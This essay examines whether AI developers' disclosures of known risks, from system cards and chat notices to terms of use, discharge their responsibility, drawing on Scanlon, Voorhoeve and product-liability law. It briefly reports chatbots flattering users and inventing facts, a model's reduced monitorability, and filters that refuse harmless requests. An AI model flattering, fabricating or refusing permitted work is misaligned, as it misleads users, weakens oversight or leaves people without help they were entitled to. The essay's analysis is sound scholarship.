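# Does disclosing known AI risks discharge a developer's responsibility to users?

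## What AI developers disclose, and to whom

Companies that build AI systems release them with faults they know about. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to generate answers. Many of its answers are useful, but it sometimes makes up a date, a quotation or a scientific study and presents it as fluently as a real one, an error the industry calls a hallucination. Developers also know of other hazards, such as sycophancy (the tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong) and the help a model might give to someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a computer.

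Developers write at length about the hazards of their AI systems. A disclosure is any statement by a developer that makes a known risk or limitation of its system available to others, from a 200-page technical report to a one-line footnote in a chat window. People in ethics, economics and law debate whether disclosing a risk is enough or whether the developer must also reduce it, and they often have different documents in mind.

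### Where developers state known risks

The longest of these documents is the system card, a developer's published report on the capabilities, tests, known risks and safeguards of a model as released. A model card is a shorter, nominally standard document that gives a single model's intended uses, performance and limitations. But the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that the contents differed so much between firms that readers could not meaningfully compare models.

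Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model the company released in September 2026 and upgraded in November, runs to more than 200 pages. It reports that on closed-book questions, which a model must answer without looking anything up, the new model declined to answer less often than its predecessor, "giving both more correct and more incorrect answers". OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model's "monitorability", roughly how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour, "has decreased" relative to an earlier model.

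The likely readers of system cards are researchers, journalists, regulators and competitors, and even they skim. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post, a regular reviewer of system cards conceded that some skipping was unavoidable with a 319-page card. Researchers at Berkeley told NTIA that long cards are "incredibly important" but do not meet the needs of users or people affected by AI systems. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats for documenting AI and 22 empirical studies of documentation in use, and concluded that no single form can serve every group equally well. A dense technical report that suits an AI researcher may be incomprehensible to almost everyone else.

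Users are far more likely to see the notice inside the product. *Users Need to Know When They're Doing Factual Research*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes ChatGPT's notice as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important information." BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes Gemini's standing footnote as "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it."

Users who look beyond these one-line notices can find help pages. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises people to treat the chatbot as "a first draft, not a final source" and admits that ChatGPT may express high confidence in a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* says more bluntly that Claude can write things that "might look correct but are very mistaken". Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* asks users not to rely on Gemini for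 medical, legal or financial advice.

Terms of use have the widest formal audience, since everyone who uses the service accepts them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect for American consumers on 1 January 2026, state that "Output may not always be accurate" and oblige users to check the output before they use or share it. A clause in capital letters states that users agree that any use of the output is "at your sole risk". OpenAI caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is more. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, companies that buy the service are likewise "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Probably few people read any of this when they sign up, and the careful readers are lawyers and arbitrators who consult the terms after something has gone wrong.

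Laws now require developers to disclose some information. In its system card, Anthropic names two sets of rules that apply to it: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act. The company explains how it meets them in a separate compliance framework, which sets out its "technical and organizational protocols for systemic risk assessment and mitigation". Regulators are the natural readers of such a document. NTIA observed that a developer might also give the government information about large training runs in confidence.

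### Warnings, disclaimers and mitigations

A warning is a disclosure addressed to the person at risk and meant to change what that person does. A disclaimer is a statement meant to limit what the firm can be held to, whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour. The two often share a paragraph, which makes them easy to confuse, but OpenAI's own contracts separate them. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same accuracy warning as the American version, word for word. For consumers, though, the "sole risk" clause and the $100 cap are gone. OpenAI promises instead to provide the service with "reasonable skill and care", and disputes can go to the user's local courts. (The cap returns in an addendum for people who use the service for business.)

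In its European terms, OpenAI declines responsibility for many kinds of loss, but not for loss that was "reasonably foreseeable" when the user agreed to the terms. A company that has warned of an error will find it hard to argue that the same error was unforeseeable. In Europe, the warning may therefore add to OpenAI's responsibility.

Mitigation is a change to the product or its release that lowers the chance or severity of harm without relying on the user's caution. Anthropic sells the same model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Fable has safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company states that the safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users".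 These measures work without the public having to read or remember anything. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, and it also added automatic monitoring wherever outside customers let the model use tools, which it says takes significant computing resources. The danger that remains after such measures is the residual risk.

A change to a developer's rules can be mistaken for mitigation. In October 2025 OpenAI revised its rules to bar users from using its services for tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". This moved the duty to involve a professional onto users, but some lawyers took it for a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that the chatbot would still draft a contract for anyone who asked, and OpenAI confirmed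 that it had not changed the model's behaviour.

The industry uses words like "disclaimer" loosely. *Google Gemini*, an example in Microsoft's guidelines for designing AI products, calls Gemini's footnote a "disclaimer" but also presents it as a technique for reducing overreliance, which means acting on an AI system's output when it is wrong. "Warning" is a better term, since the footnote helps only if the user does some checking. Microsoft adds that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them on actual users.

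### What a disclosure can do

A disclosure can help people decide whether to use an AI system, for which tasks, and over which competitors. To do so, it must reach them before they commit to a system. It must also distinguish that system from others, because a statement that is equally true of every chatbot gives people no reason to choose one over another.

Disclosure can make use safer when it arrives at the right moment and points to something the reader can do. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* comes closer to this than the notice in the chat window. OpenAI explains there that made-up answers are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are very complex or specific, or when the answer depends on recent information, and a teenager could act on that. A forum user who quoted ChatGPT's notice complained that it was "technically correct" but still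 missed the danger, because people move from asking for writing help to asking for facts without noticing, and the mistakes they then get are plausible.

Disclosure can also let experts and regulators scrutinise the firm. When Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted the company's judgement on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment. He rejected its decision that the model had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds, citing an outside estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He could argue this publicly only because the company had published its conclusion and some of its reasons.

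A disclosure can also limit the firm's liability. For this purpose it hardly matters whether anyone reads the text, because under the American terms, using the service counts as agreeing to everything in them.

A disclosure that succeeds at one of these tasks may still fail at the others. Anthropic's disclosure that its model gave more wrong answers to closed-book questions than its predecessor is useful for scrutiny because it is specific and unflattering enough to be credible. But a student using Claude to revise for an exam will almost certainly never see it. If she did, she would know that errors had become more common on that kind of question, but not which of the answers she received were wrong. The disclosure also doesn't shield Anthropic, because it is a written record that the company knew about the problem.

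### Three meanings of "discharge"

The question of whether disclosure discharges a developer's responsibility can cover up to three issues: whether the developer has met its moral obligations to the user, whether the user can still win a legal claim against it, and how much blame it deserves. Someone who lends a neighbour a car with weak brakes and mentions the brakes has behaved better than someone who keeps quiet, and deserves less blame if there is a crash. The lender may still have been obliged to get the brakes repaired, and a court might rule for either the lender or the neighbour.

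OpenAI's two consumer contracts show why the legal answer does not settle the moral question. A consumer in Denver and a consumer in Dublin can use the same chatbot under the same accuracy warning, but the contract in Dublin gives the consumer more protection. It is hard to see why OpenAI would morally owe less to the consumer in Denver. The legal answer is also unsettled. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who co-heads an AI practice, said of OpenAI's revised rules on professional advice, "who knows if this is going to be sufficient," in comments to Bloomberg Government.

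### Two views of what the developer owes

One view is that adults who have been told about a risk may decide for themselves whether to take it. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of a law firm, expressed a version of this view when she told Bloomberg Government that people bear "some level of responsibility" for understanding that the machine is not their lawyer, doctor or financial adviser. OpenAI similarly writes in *Responsible and safe use* that its mission "requires safe and thoughtful use by everyone".

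Several arguments support the view that disclosing known risks discharges a developer's responsibility, although the view also suits developers. A chatbot is a general tool, and only the user knows whether a given answer will go into a poem or a tax return. Some rate of error comes with the technology. Mitigation has drawbacks too, including for users, since Anthropic acknowledges that the filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests. Anthropic also chose to make its model's wrong answers easy to find, and if every weakness a firm published were used against it, firms would have reason to test and publish less.

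The opposing view is that whoever builds a product and profits from it must make it reasonably safe, and that a warning covers only the risks that remain. The developer has the test results and can correct a fault once for everybody, whereas users who are only warned must each catch it every time, with less information. Product liability law makes a related distinction between a failure to warn and a defect in design. People who hold this view ask whether the developer could have reduced the risk at a tolerable cost before it asked users to look out for it, so they do not demand a chatbot that never errs. They can also point out that not every user is the informed adult of the first view, since OpenAI admits users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission.

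Both sides can use the closed-book result. A model that declines to answer more often will make fewer mistakes and be less helpful, and some users would gladly accept more errors to get more answers. But Anthropic set that balance for users when it trained the model, then reported the outcome in a document that few of them will open.

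## Moral arguments: does a warned user take on the risk?

The view that informed adults may decide for themselves which risks to take rests on an old argument from consent, expressed in the Latin maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, roughly "a willing person suffers no wrong". A climber who understands that people fall off climbing walls, and climbs anyway, has no grievance against the wall's owner if he falls. If the same reasoning applies to chatbots, a developer that has told its users about a fault has no further responsibility when the fault hurts one of them.

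### The argument from consent

The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, called this the Forfeiture View and stated it carefully before rejecting it: a person who could have avoided an outcome, and knowingly passed up the chance, cannot complain about the result. Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, adds some qualifications that a sensible defender would want. Applied to a chatbot, the argument runs like this:

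1. The user knows about the risk.
2. The user has a reasonable way of avoiding it.
3. The user freely and consciously passes up that way.
4. There is a good reason for the risk to come with the product.
5. Anyone of whom all this is true has no complaint if the harm comes about.
6. So the user has no complaint against the developer.

In a hypothetical case, a man asks a chatbot whether he can take a cold remedy with his blood pressure tablets. The usual notice below the chat window warns that the chatbot can make mistakes. The chatbot gives him a fluent, reassuring answer that is wrong. He takes both medicines and spends two nights in hospital.

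The user knew only that chatbots make mistakes. He didn't know that this answer was wrong, or how often answers about medicines are wrong. The climber knows much more about his risk, because he can see how high he is and feel his grip slipping.

The second premise looks strong for this question, since he could have phoned a pharmacist in ten minutes. It is much weaker for someone who asks a chatbot forty questions a day at work. Checking all forty answers might take longer than working without the chatbot, and checking only the doubtful ones helps little when wrong answers look as good as right ones.

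The third premise probably fails as stated. The man has seen the notice hundreds of times and most likely gave it no thought. He never decided to skip the pharmacist, so he did not consciously pass anything up. He may still be at fault for that, but that is a separate question. On the fourth premise, developers choose part of the error rate themselves, as Anthropic did with closed-book questions.

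A defender of the argument can fix most of these problems by limiting it to users who understood the danger, had an easy check available and deliberately skipped it. Some users must fit that description. Whether they still have a legitimate complaint depends on premise 5, a moral claim that no fact about chatbots can settle.

### What a click on "Agree" can do

One way to support the third premise is to appeal to a contract. Anyone who accepts OpenAI's American terms, with their "sole risk" clause, has at least done something, even if it was only to click a button. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, starts with a similar case, in which someone rushing to finish a project accepts the terms of a software update unread, then wonders whether he has signed over half his income to Bill Gates.

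On what Scanlon calls the will-based view, consent has moral force because it expresses the person's will, and ignorance or coercion cancels that force. The hurried user therefore owes Bill Gates nothing, since he never meant to give anything away. But by the same reasoning, hardly any of the terms would bind him, and the ones about accuracy wouldn't either.

Scanlon thinks that this view fails in more ordinary cases. Suppose his gym is closing and notifies members that it will give away anything left in their lockers after 1 April. He means to collect his tennis racquet but forgets. The gym may give it to charity even though he never decided to part with it, because he had the choice of keeping it. Scanlon treats waivers similarly. A climber who is distracted and signs a waiver without reading it may still have given up his right to complain if he should reasonably have understood what he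 was signing.

This helps developers, because "I never read it" is no longer an automatic excuse. But the account also limits what a user can waive with a click. Whether a waiver counts depends partly on how much is at stake for the person who signs, and on how much it would burden others if such waivers did not bind. Where the stakes are very high, as in marriage or the transfer of a fortune, perhaps only an explicit and deliberate act protects people enough. A user's health is near the top of this scale, far above an old racquet, so the man with the tablets gave only very weak consent to a stay in hospital when he scrolled past a clause at sign-up.

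### The hazardous waste case

Scanlon's best-known example involves a public hazard rather than a contract. Town officials have to dig up hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes and move it somewhere safer before it seeps into the water supply. The work will release chemicals that damage the lungs of especially sensitive people who breathe them in directly. So the officials choose a remote new site, fence off both sites and put up large warning signs. They do the work when few people are about, wet the material down and carry it in covered trucks. They also use newspapers, mailings, radio, television and sound trucks to tell residents to stay indoors.

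Some residents get hurt anyway. One man, whom Voorhoeve calls Walker, never hears about the danger and goes for his usual walk. A woman he calls Curious hears the warnings, but sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence to see how the job is done. Scanlon stipulates that the officials did everything they reasonably could for both of them, so neither can complain.

Yet the reasons seem different: Walker cannot complain because the officials only had to spend so much on reaching him, whereas Curious cannot complain, apparently, because she chose to take the risk. The Forfeiture View captures this reaction well without assuming that foolish people deserve to suffer. Scanlon imagines another woman who knows the danger, considers her age and health, and decides to spend a perfect day outdoors on a project she cares about. Her choice is sensible, and she is as responsible for what happens to her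 as Curious is.

Scanlon's own account, which he calls the Value of Choice, begins with the reasons people have for wanting choices. Ordering for yourself in a restaurant has instrumental value because it makes you more likely to enjoy the meal. Choosing your wife's anniversary present yourself has demonstrative value because the present then shows your feelings and your taste. A choice has symbolic value when losing it would mark you as incompetent. Only instrumental value matters in the waste case, since nobody wants the opportunity to breathe in toxic chemicals. The warning is valuable because it makes injury less likely, so it is a precaution like the fences and the covered trucks. Whether Curious can complain depends on whether enough was done for her, counting all of these precautions together.

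This rests on contractualism, Scanlon's general theory of morality, which holds that an act is right if it accords with principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People could reasonably reject a principle that freed others from every further precaution once they had issued a warning. They know that they often choose badly, sometimes even when they understand the risks, and they can reasonably want some protection against their own mistakes.

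Scanlon argues that Curious seems more responsible than Walker because she had a valuable chance to avoid the harm and he did not, even though she used it poorly. He supports this with the example of a resident who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. This resident never decided to take a risk, yet he seems as responsible as Curious. If so, her conscious decision can't be what makes her more responsible than Walker.

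The two accounts lead to different verdicts when the officials skip easy precautions. Suppose they had warned everyone thoroughly but left the trucks uncovered to save a little money. Curious still has no complaint on the bare Forfeiture View, because she knew the risk and chose to take it, but she has one on Scanlon's view, because the officials could easily have done more. A defender of forfeiture can use premise 4 to reach Scanlon's verdict, but only by conceding that the precautions matter as well as the choice.

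Scanlon also explains why forfeiture is so tempting. A person's choice is usually the last thing to happen before the outcome, so it is easier to notice than the conditions already in place. This fits the case of the man with the tablets well. His failure to ring the pharmacist is the last event before the harm, while the developer trained and tested the model months earlier and out of sight.

The analogy is imperfect because the officials had to move the waste, and leaving it in place would have been worse for everybody, whereas no company has to release a chatbot on a particular day. The company also makes money from the release, which seems to raise the standard for doing enough. On the other hand, users can give up a chatbot more easily than residents can leave town. The account also extends beyond governments. In *Private law and the value of choice*, Voyiakis applies it to contract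 and accident law, arguing that a rule may make people bear a burden as long as they have reason to value the opportunities it gives them to affect what happens to them.

### Objections to Scanlon's account

Voorhoeve thinks neither account is right. He changes the example so that the officials must choose among three policies, each of which will predictably hurt one person whom nobody can identify in advance. Two of the policies differ only in how the officials warn people, while the third makes the work itself less dangerous.

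| Policy | What happens to Walker | What happens to Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone: a standard warning that reaches every resident | Stays indoors, healthy | Goes to look, severe and permanent lung damage |
| Vivid Warning: a more persuasive and more expensive warning that misses one resident | Never hears of the danger, severe and permanent lung damage | Stays indoors, healthy |
| Low Emissions: a cover over the work, which leaves too little money to warn everyone | Never hears of the danger, a cough for a week | Stays indoors, healthy |

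Voorhoeve expects most people to prefer Inform Everyone to Vivid Warning, because Curious could have avoided her injury and Walker could not. Most of the surveys he cites support this expectation. But Scanlon has trouble explaining the preference. If a warning is valuable only because it makes injury less likely, it was worthless to Curious, since it aroused her curiosity.

In his later book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon answers that warnings are valuable to people in general, and that moral principles have to be based on general reasons because finding out about every individual would take too many resources. Voorhoeve replies that the officials already know that a standard warning will leave someone like Curious at risk, and that they don't need to know who she is. Governments routinely use this kind of knowledge, for example when they replace the written warnings on cigarette packets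 with pictures because pictures work better.

His reply applies even more strongly to software, because a developer can measure how people behave after they see a notice. If it finds that many of them carry on exactly as before, it cannot defend the notice by pointing to how people in general might be expected to respond.

Voorhoeve uses the Low Emissions case to argue against forfeiture. On the Forfeiture View, Walker could complain about his cough because nobody told him of the danger, but Curious, who was warned, could not complain about her ruined lungs. A defender of the view must therefore choose Inform Everyone, and let one person suffer permanent lung damage to spare another a week of coughing. This is very hard to accept. The equivalent for a developer would be to spend its last dollar on a more prominent notice when the same dollar would have made the model's mistakes much less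 harmful.

Voorhoeve's alternative is the Potential Value of Opportunities. If a person is informed and capable, we should judge her situation by the options open to her, and mark it down according to how strongly she is inclined to choose a bad one and how bad it would be. If a person could not reasonably be expected to avoid the harm, we should look only at how he ends up. Writing V for the value of someone's situation, this gives

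V(Walker, Low Emissions) > V(Curious, Inform Everyone) > V(Walker, Vivid Warning).

The right-hand comparison follows from the theory, because a chance to escape an injury is better than the certainty of suffering it. The left-hand one rests on Voorhoeve's judgement that the danger to Curious is so much greater than a cough that it outweighs the fact that she could have avoided it. He has no scale for comparing the two. So on his view a good warning counts for something and a large enough reduction in harm counts for more, but nobody can work out from the theory how large that reduction must be for a chatbot.

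Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, doubts that the officials gave Curious any protection at all. Scanlon had drawn on work by the philosopher Johann Frick to compare a warning with a vaccine. If everyone gets a vaccine that works for 95% of people, and nobody can know whom it will fail, then even the unlucky 5% had some protection, because it lowered their risk. Stemplowska has three replies:

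- People who ignore warnings are often predictable. Most of us know someone who will text while driving whatever anyone tells them. Warning such a person is like showing a two-year-old a contaminated biscuit and telling her not to eat it.
- Some warnings provoke the behaviour they are meant to prevent, as this one did with Curious. A better comparison is a vaccine that always prevents the disease but has a fatal side effect in 5% of people, who could surely complain.
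- Scanlon holds that a lottery in which 95% of people get a perfect vaccine and the rest get a placebo fails to protect the placebo group. But everyone in the lottery starts with the same 95% chance as everyone who gets the imperfect vaccine, so it is not clear why one scheme protects them all and the other does not.

The second reply matters for AI because designers can't assume that a notice will at worst do nothing, as Microsoft's guidelines recognise.

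Stemplowska assumes throughout that earlier causes determine everything we do, and readers who reject this assumption may find Curious easier to blame. On her own narrow proposal, people become responsible for harm to themselves when they risk it without caring about the burden on others, like a driver who texts at the wheel and relies on the public health service to treat his injuries. The man with the tablets does not act this way, and neither do most people who believe a wrong answer.

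*Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (Scanlon 2013) responds to her paper *Harmful Choices* (Stemplowska 2013). Scanlon argues that Voorhoeve's example exposes a problem in how contractualism deals with risk, but doesn't undermine the Value of Choice account. He also departs from his earlier work by accepting that we should sometimes consider the risk of harm beforehand (ex ante) instead of the harm that someone ends up suffering (ex post). This could make a large difference for a product with millions of users. Beforehand, each user faces a small chance of injury and can expect a good deal of benefit, so the release is fairly easy to justify to them all. If we consider the harm afterwards, the developer has to explain to a user in hospital why it didn't do more.

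The philosopher Andrew Williams questions an assumption behind the whole dispute, that a person's choice must settle who bears the resulting burdens. Williams (2006), in *Liberty, liability and contractualism*, distinguishes which decisions people should be free to make from who should bear the burdens of those decisions. For instance, parents may have the right to decide how many children to have, but that leaves open how much of the cost they should bear alone. According to an essay in Boston Review, Williams is among several philosophers who argue that the concept of equality of opportunity does not require us to give choice any weight, and its supporters can give choice a little weight or a lot.

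If that is right, a user's failure to check an answer might reduce what the developer owes without cancelling it. Scanlon's account partly allows for this too. Stemplowska points out that he thinks a person with no complaint about how she was injured may still have a claim to help. Curious, for example, may still be entitled to treatment even though she brought her illness on herself.

### Is it paternalistic to demand more than a warning?

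Developers can reply that adults who know a chatbot makes mistakes may still want one that answers everything, and that denying them one for their own good is paternalism.

Scanlon takes the worry seriously, because the demonstrative and symbolic values of choice are real. People resent laws that treat them as incompetent when they think they simply care about different things from the majority. He suggests that a restriction for people's own good is likely to seem justified when the people choosing are likely to suffer a very serious loss, their own judgement is a poor safeguard in the circumstances, they lose little self-expression, and the tendency to choose badly is so common that the restriction does not single out any group as inferior.

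Many mitigations don't raise this problem because they take away nothing that users want. Reducing how often a model makes things up is one example. Scanlon remarks that we don't value having the opportunity to choose cancer, and presumably nobody values the opportunity to believe in a drug interaction that a model invented.

The objection is stronger when the safer model is also less useful, as when it declines to discuss medicines. There are still reasons to prefer the safer model, since the possible loss is serious, a layperson cannot easily spot the wrong answers, and trusting a fluent reply hardly shows low intelligence. But a woman who has managed a chronic illness for twenty years may care a great deal about making her own decisions about her body, so a refusal would matter much more to her than to a healthy user. There may be no setting that suits them both. Scanlon observes that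 moral argument usually has to rely on "normalized" values, rough estimates of how much a kind of choice matters to people, and these will be wrong for some.

Small interruptions are easier to defend. Some drivers regard even the brief seat-belt buzzer as a real loss of freedom. Scanlon thinks the loss is trivial, and that the choice of whether to buckle up is worth more with the buzzer than without it. A prompt to call a pharmacist, shown beside an AI's answer about medicines, is much more like the buzzer than like a ban.

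There is also a positive case for leaving users to manage the risks, since most people look after their own safety more attentively than others would and don't want strangers supervising them. Scanlon thinks this is why giving people the chance to avoid a danger often counts as doing enough for them, provided they have that chance under favourable circumstances. If Williams is right to separate liberty from liability, the case against paternalism supports a user's freedom to use an unreliable chatbot but doesn't show that the user must bear the whole loss when it fails.

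### Users who are badly placed to choose

Voorhoeve quotes a passage from *What We Owe to Each Other* in which Scanlon considers a fourteen-year-old who signs a long-term contract without an adult's guidance. Scanlon thinks the contract should not bind, because although many fourteen-year-olds choose wisely, they are "so likely not to do so". Voorhoeve thinks a defender of forfeiture can agree, because a fourteen-year-old typically lacks the experience and self-control that make it fair to ask people to look out for themselves. So on either theory, a notice does little to shift responsibility to a child. OpenAI requires parental permission for teenagers, but this may not supply the missing guidance, since a parent who gave permission months ago is probably not supervising the child's conversations.

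Adults are not always much better placed. Scanlon points out that the value of a choice depends on the conditions in which a person makes it, and can be negative, as for someone who reliably makes bad decisions when drunk. Voorhoeve describes several ways people with full information still choose badly. Some never think about the information, and others talk themselves into a convenient belief. A smoker may believe the warning on the packet but not feel its force until he sees pictures of people dying of lung cancer.

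A lonely or distressed person who uses a chatbot for company could easily be in the smoker's position. She may have read that chatbots tend to flatter people, and believe it, yet still feel that the one she talks to every night means what it says. A defender of forfeiture could exempt her because she is in no state to reflect calmly. That protects her in theory, but a standing notice is the same for every user, whatever their state. If the developer knows that some users will be in crisis, it has a reason to protect them in ways that don't depend on their judgement.

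Other users can think clearly but have no other source of advice. A tenant facing an eviction hearing may need a lawyer to "check important information" but be unable to afford one. Scanlon discusses a similar problem in the economics of poverty. If people's circumstances make it very unlikely that anyone would escape them, the mere opportunity to try does little for those people and doesn't justify how they end up, even if the choice was really theirs.

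The tenant could have avoided bad legal advice by not asking for any, but this does little to show that the tenant took on the risk. A lecture handout from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2022) makes the same point about road accidents. People could avoid injury by never walking near traffic, just as they could by not riding motorcycles. On the handout's approach, whether people keep their claim to health care after taking a risk depends on how strong their reasons for taking it were. The tenant had very strong reasons for asking.

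This doesn't mean the developer should turn the tenant away. A chatbot may be the best legal help she can get, and withdrawing it for her safety could leave her with none. Stemplowska adds that people can lack a complaint about a harm even when nobody gave them an adequate chance to avoid it, if protecting them would have burdened others too much. So the developer probably owes the tenant the most reliable answers it can provide at a reasonable cost, rather than a sterner notice, which would not help her.

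### People who never used the product

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot about a local builder, and the chatbot makes up a fraud conviction, so she hires someone else. The builder has never used a chatbot. He saw no notice, accepted no terms and could not have avoided the harm, so the first three premises of the consent argument are false in his case. The homeowner's contract with the developer does not remove his complaint either, because she cannot waive it on his behalf.

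The builder never had the choice on Scanlon's account either. His position is the same as Walker's or slightly worse, because the officials at least tried to reach Walker. The developer's only defence against him is that it had done enough by other means and that doing more would have been inordinately expensive.

The notice might be one of those means. If it leads the homeowner to check the story, it protects the builder the way a covered truck protects the people it passes. How much it protects him depends on how often users check, which experiments would need to measure.

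The homeowner may share the blame if she saw the notice and repeated the story to her neighbours. Kugelberg (2021), in *Values for victims and vectors of disease*, argues that Scanlon developed the Value of Choice view to decide when the state may stop people from making choices that harm themselves and others, and applies it to pandemic lockdowns. In an epidemic, the same person can catch a disease and pass it on, much as a user can believe a false answer and repeat it. But the homeowner's share of the blame does not obviously reduce the developer's, because both may have failed to take reasonable care.

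A developer that had done enough might still owe the builder something. Lawyers call responsibility without fault strict liability, and one argument for it is that whoever profits from a risky activity should in fairness compensate the people it injures. Philosophers have not settled how far this argument extends. *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, a commentary on a recent book that defends some forms of strict liability, describes many of the book's arguments as cogent but says the book's appeal to fairness needs more work.

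### Conditions for shifting responsibility

A warning can move responsibility to a user, then, but only if a fair amount else is in place:

- The user could reasonably be expected to notice and understand it before relying on the system.
- It is specific enough to act on, so that she can tell which uses are dangerous or what to do about them.
- She can afford to act on it, in money and in time.
- She is old enough, and in a fit enough state, for it to be fair to leave the decision to her.
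- The developer has no good evidence that people like her will disregard it.
- The developer has already reduced the risk in the ways that it could without inordinate cost.

Defenders of forfeiture can accept the first four conditions, which only spell out what it means to choose knowingly and freely. They will resist the last two, where the objections to their view are strongest. If a developer can foresee that a notice will not work for many users, and could have made the product safer at modest cost, it is hard to see why the users' choices should excuse the developer. Even a warning that meets all six conditions removes only the complaint of the person who received it, so the man with the tablets might have no complaint while the builder still had one.

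## Why a warning does not always replace a safer design

Safety engineers have long held that whoever makes something dangerous should reduce the danger before asking others to watch out for it. They rank warnings last among the ways of dealing with a hazard.

### Remove, guard, then warn

*Remove Child Before Washing* (Moore and Lewis, 2021) sets out the usual order for consumer products. The manufacturer should first design the hazard out. If that would ruin the product, it should guard against the hazard, and it should rely on a warning only for hazards that neither step can address. A circular saw needs a blade, so manufacturers cover all of it except the part that cuts. A sticker telling people to keep their hands away would be a poor substitute for that guard.

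The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) ranks the options for workplaces in more detail. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels:

1. Elimination: remove the hazard altogether.
2. Substitution: use something safer.
3. Engineering controls: keep the hazard away from people, for example with barriers or ventilation.
4. Administrative controls: change how people work, for example through training or limits on access.
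5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators.

Warnings have no level of their own in NIOSH's hierarchy of controls, but they most resemble administrative controls because they work by changing what people do. NIOSH prefers the top three levels because they need little human action, while the bottom two, administrative controls and personal protective equipment, require continual effort from workers and supervisors. For example, a ventilation fan protects workers even when they are tired, but a respirator protects them only if they wear it properly every time.

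The man who ended up in hospital had asked a chatbot whether he could combine a cold remedy with his blood pressure tablets. The developer could have made the model decline all such questions (elimination), had it answer from a pharmacists' database instead of from what it learned in training (substitution), or let it answer freely and used a second program to block any answer that contradicted the database (an engineering control). Any of these could have prevented the harm even if he paid no attention to warnings.

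NIOSH adds that elimination and substitution are simplest and cheapest at the design stage, and that a substitute can bring new risks. For example, if a chatbot refuses every question about medicines, people may turn to a worse website. The comparison with workplaces also slightly overstates how well warnings work for AI users. An employer can train staff and check that they follow the rules, but a developer has no such control over the public.

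### The American rule

The ranking gives no figure for how much a manufacturer must spend before it may fall back on a warning. American product liability law has an answer of sorts in the Restatements, summaries of the law that a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, the American Law Institute, publishes for courts to adopt if they wish. (Lawyers still argue about how far this law covers software.)

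Under comment j of the 1965 version, a seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and heed it, and a product that was safe for anyone who followed the warning was not defective. Read literally, this would mean that the saw with the warning sticker was not defective.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, rejects that approach. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and if leaving out that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". Comment l states that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." When a manufacturer can reasonably design a risk out, it must do so rather than give a warning that leaves a "significant residuum" of the risk. When it cannot, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

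The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability illustrates this rule with the example of a worker who loses his balance while jumping onto the back step of a moving garbage truck. The compactor severs his foot. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but he can still argue that it needed a guard, because a warning cannot keep a worker from losing his balance.

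Under comment f, a court deciding whether a product is reasonably safe may consider its warnings even if a safer design exists. The court may also consider the size and probability of the harm, the cost of the safer design and its effect on how well the product works. A redesign that introduces equal or greater dangers doesn't count as an improvement.

The Texas Supreme Court split five to four over how to apply this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was inflating a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. A bright label on it, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, warned against this mismatch and against leaning over the tyre. But some of Goodrich's competitors had adopted a stronger wire for the tyre's edge by the early 1980s, and a Goodrich engineer testified that this tyre would not have exploded with that wire.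 The majority upheld the verdict against Goodrich.

Martinez knew that mixing sizes was dangerous, but he didn't realise he was doing it because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim. Similarly, the man with the tablets knew about errors in general but not about this one.

The dissenting judges reasonably pointed out that Martinez also knew not to lean over a tyre while inflating it, a precaution that would have protected him whatever the size of the rim. "Check important information" is similar advice, because it works even if the user doesn't know which answers are wrong. But checking every answer takes much more time than leaning back from a tyre.

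The majority and the dissenters both accepted comment l. The dissenters thought the label had left hardly any risk, since only one other person had ever claimed an injury from a tyre with that label. The majority thought a jury should weigh that record against the other evidence. So the rule still allows a warning to replace a safer design if the warning works well enough.

Some states may still follow the older approach. South Carolina's legislature adopted comment j in the 1970s as a guide to its statute. In *Near v. Enerco Group, Inc.* (2026), a federal appeals court asked the state's highest court whether an adequate warning defeats a design claim there. The case concerns a man who died of burns after a propane heater allegedly set his clothes on fire.

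### Latin's argument from inattention

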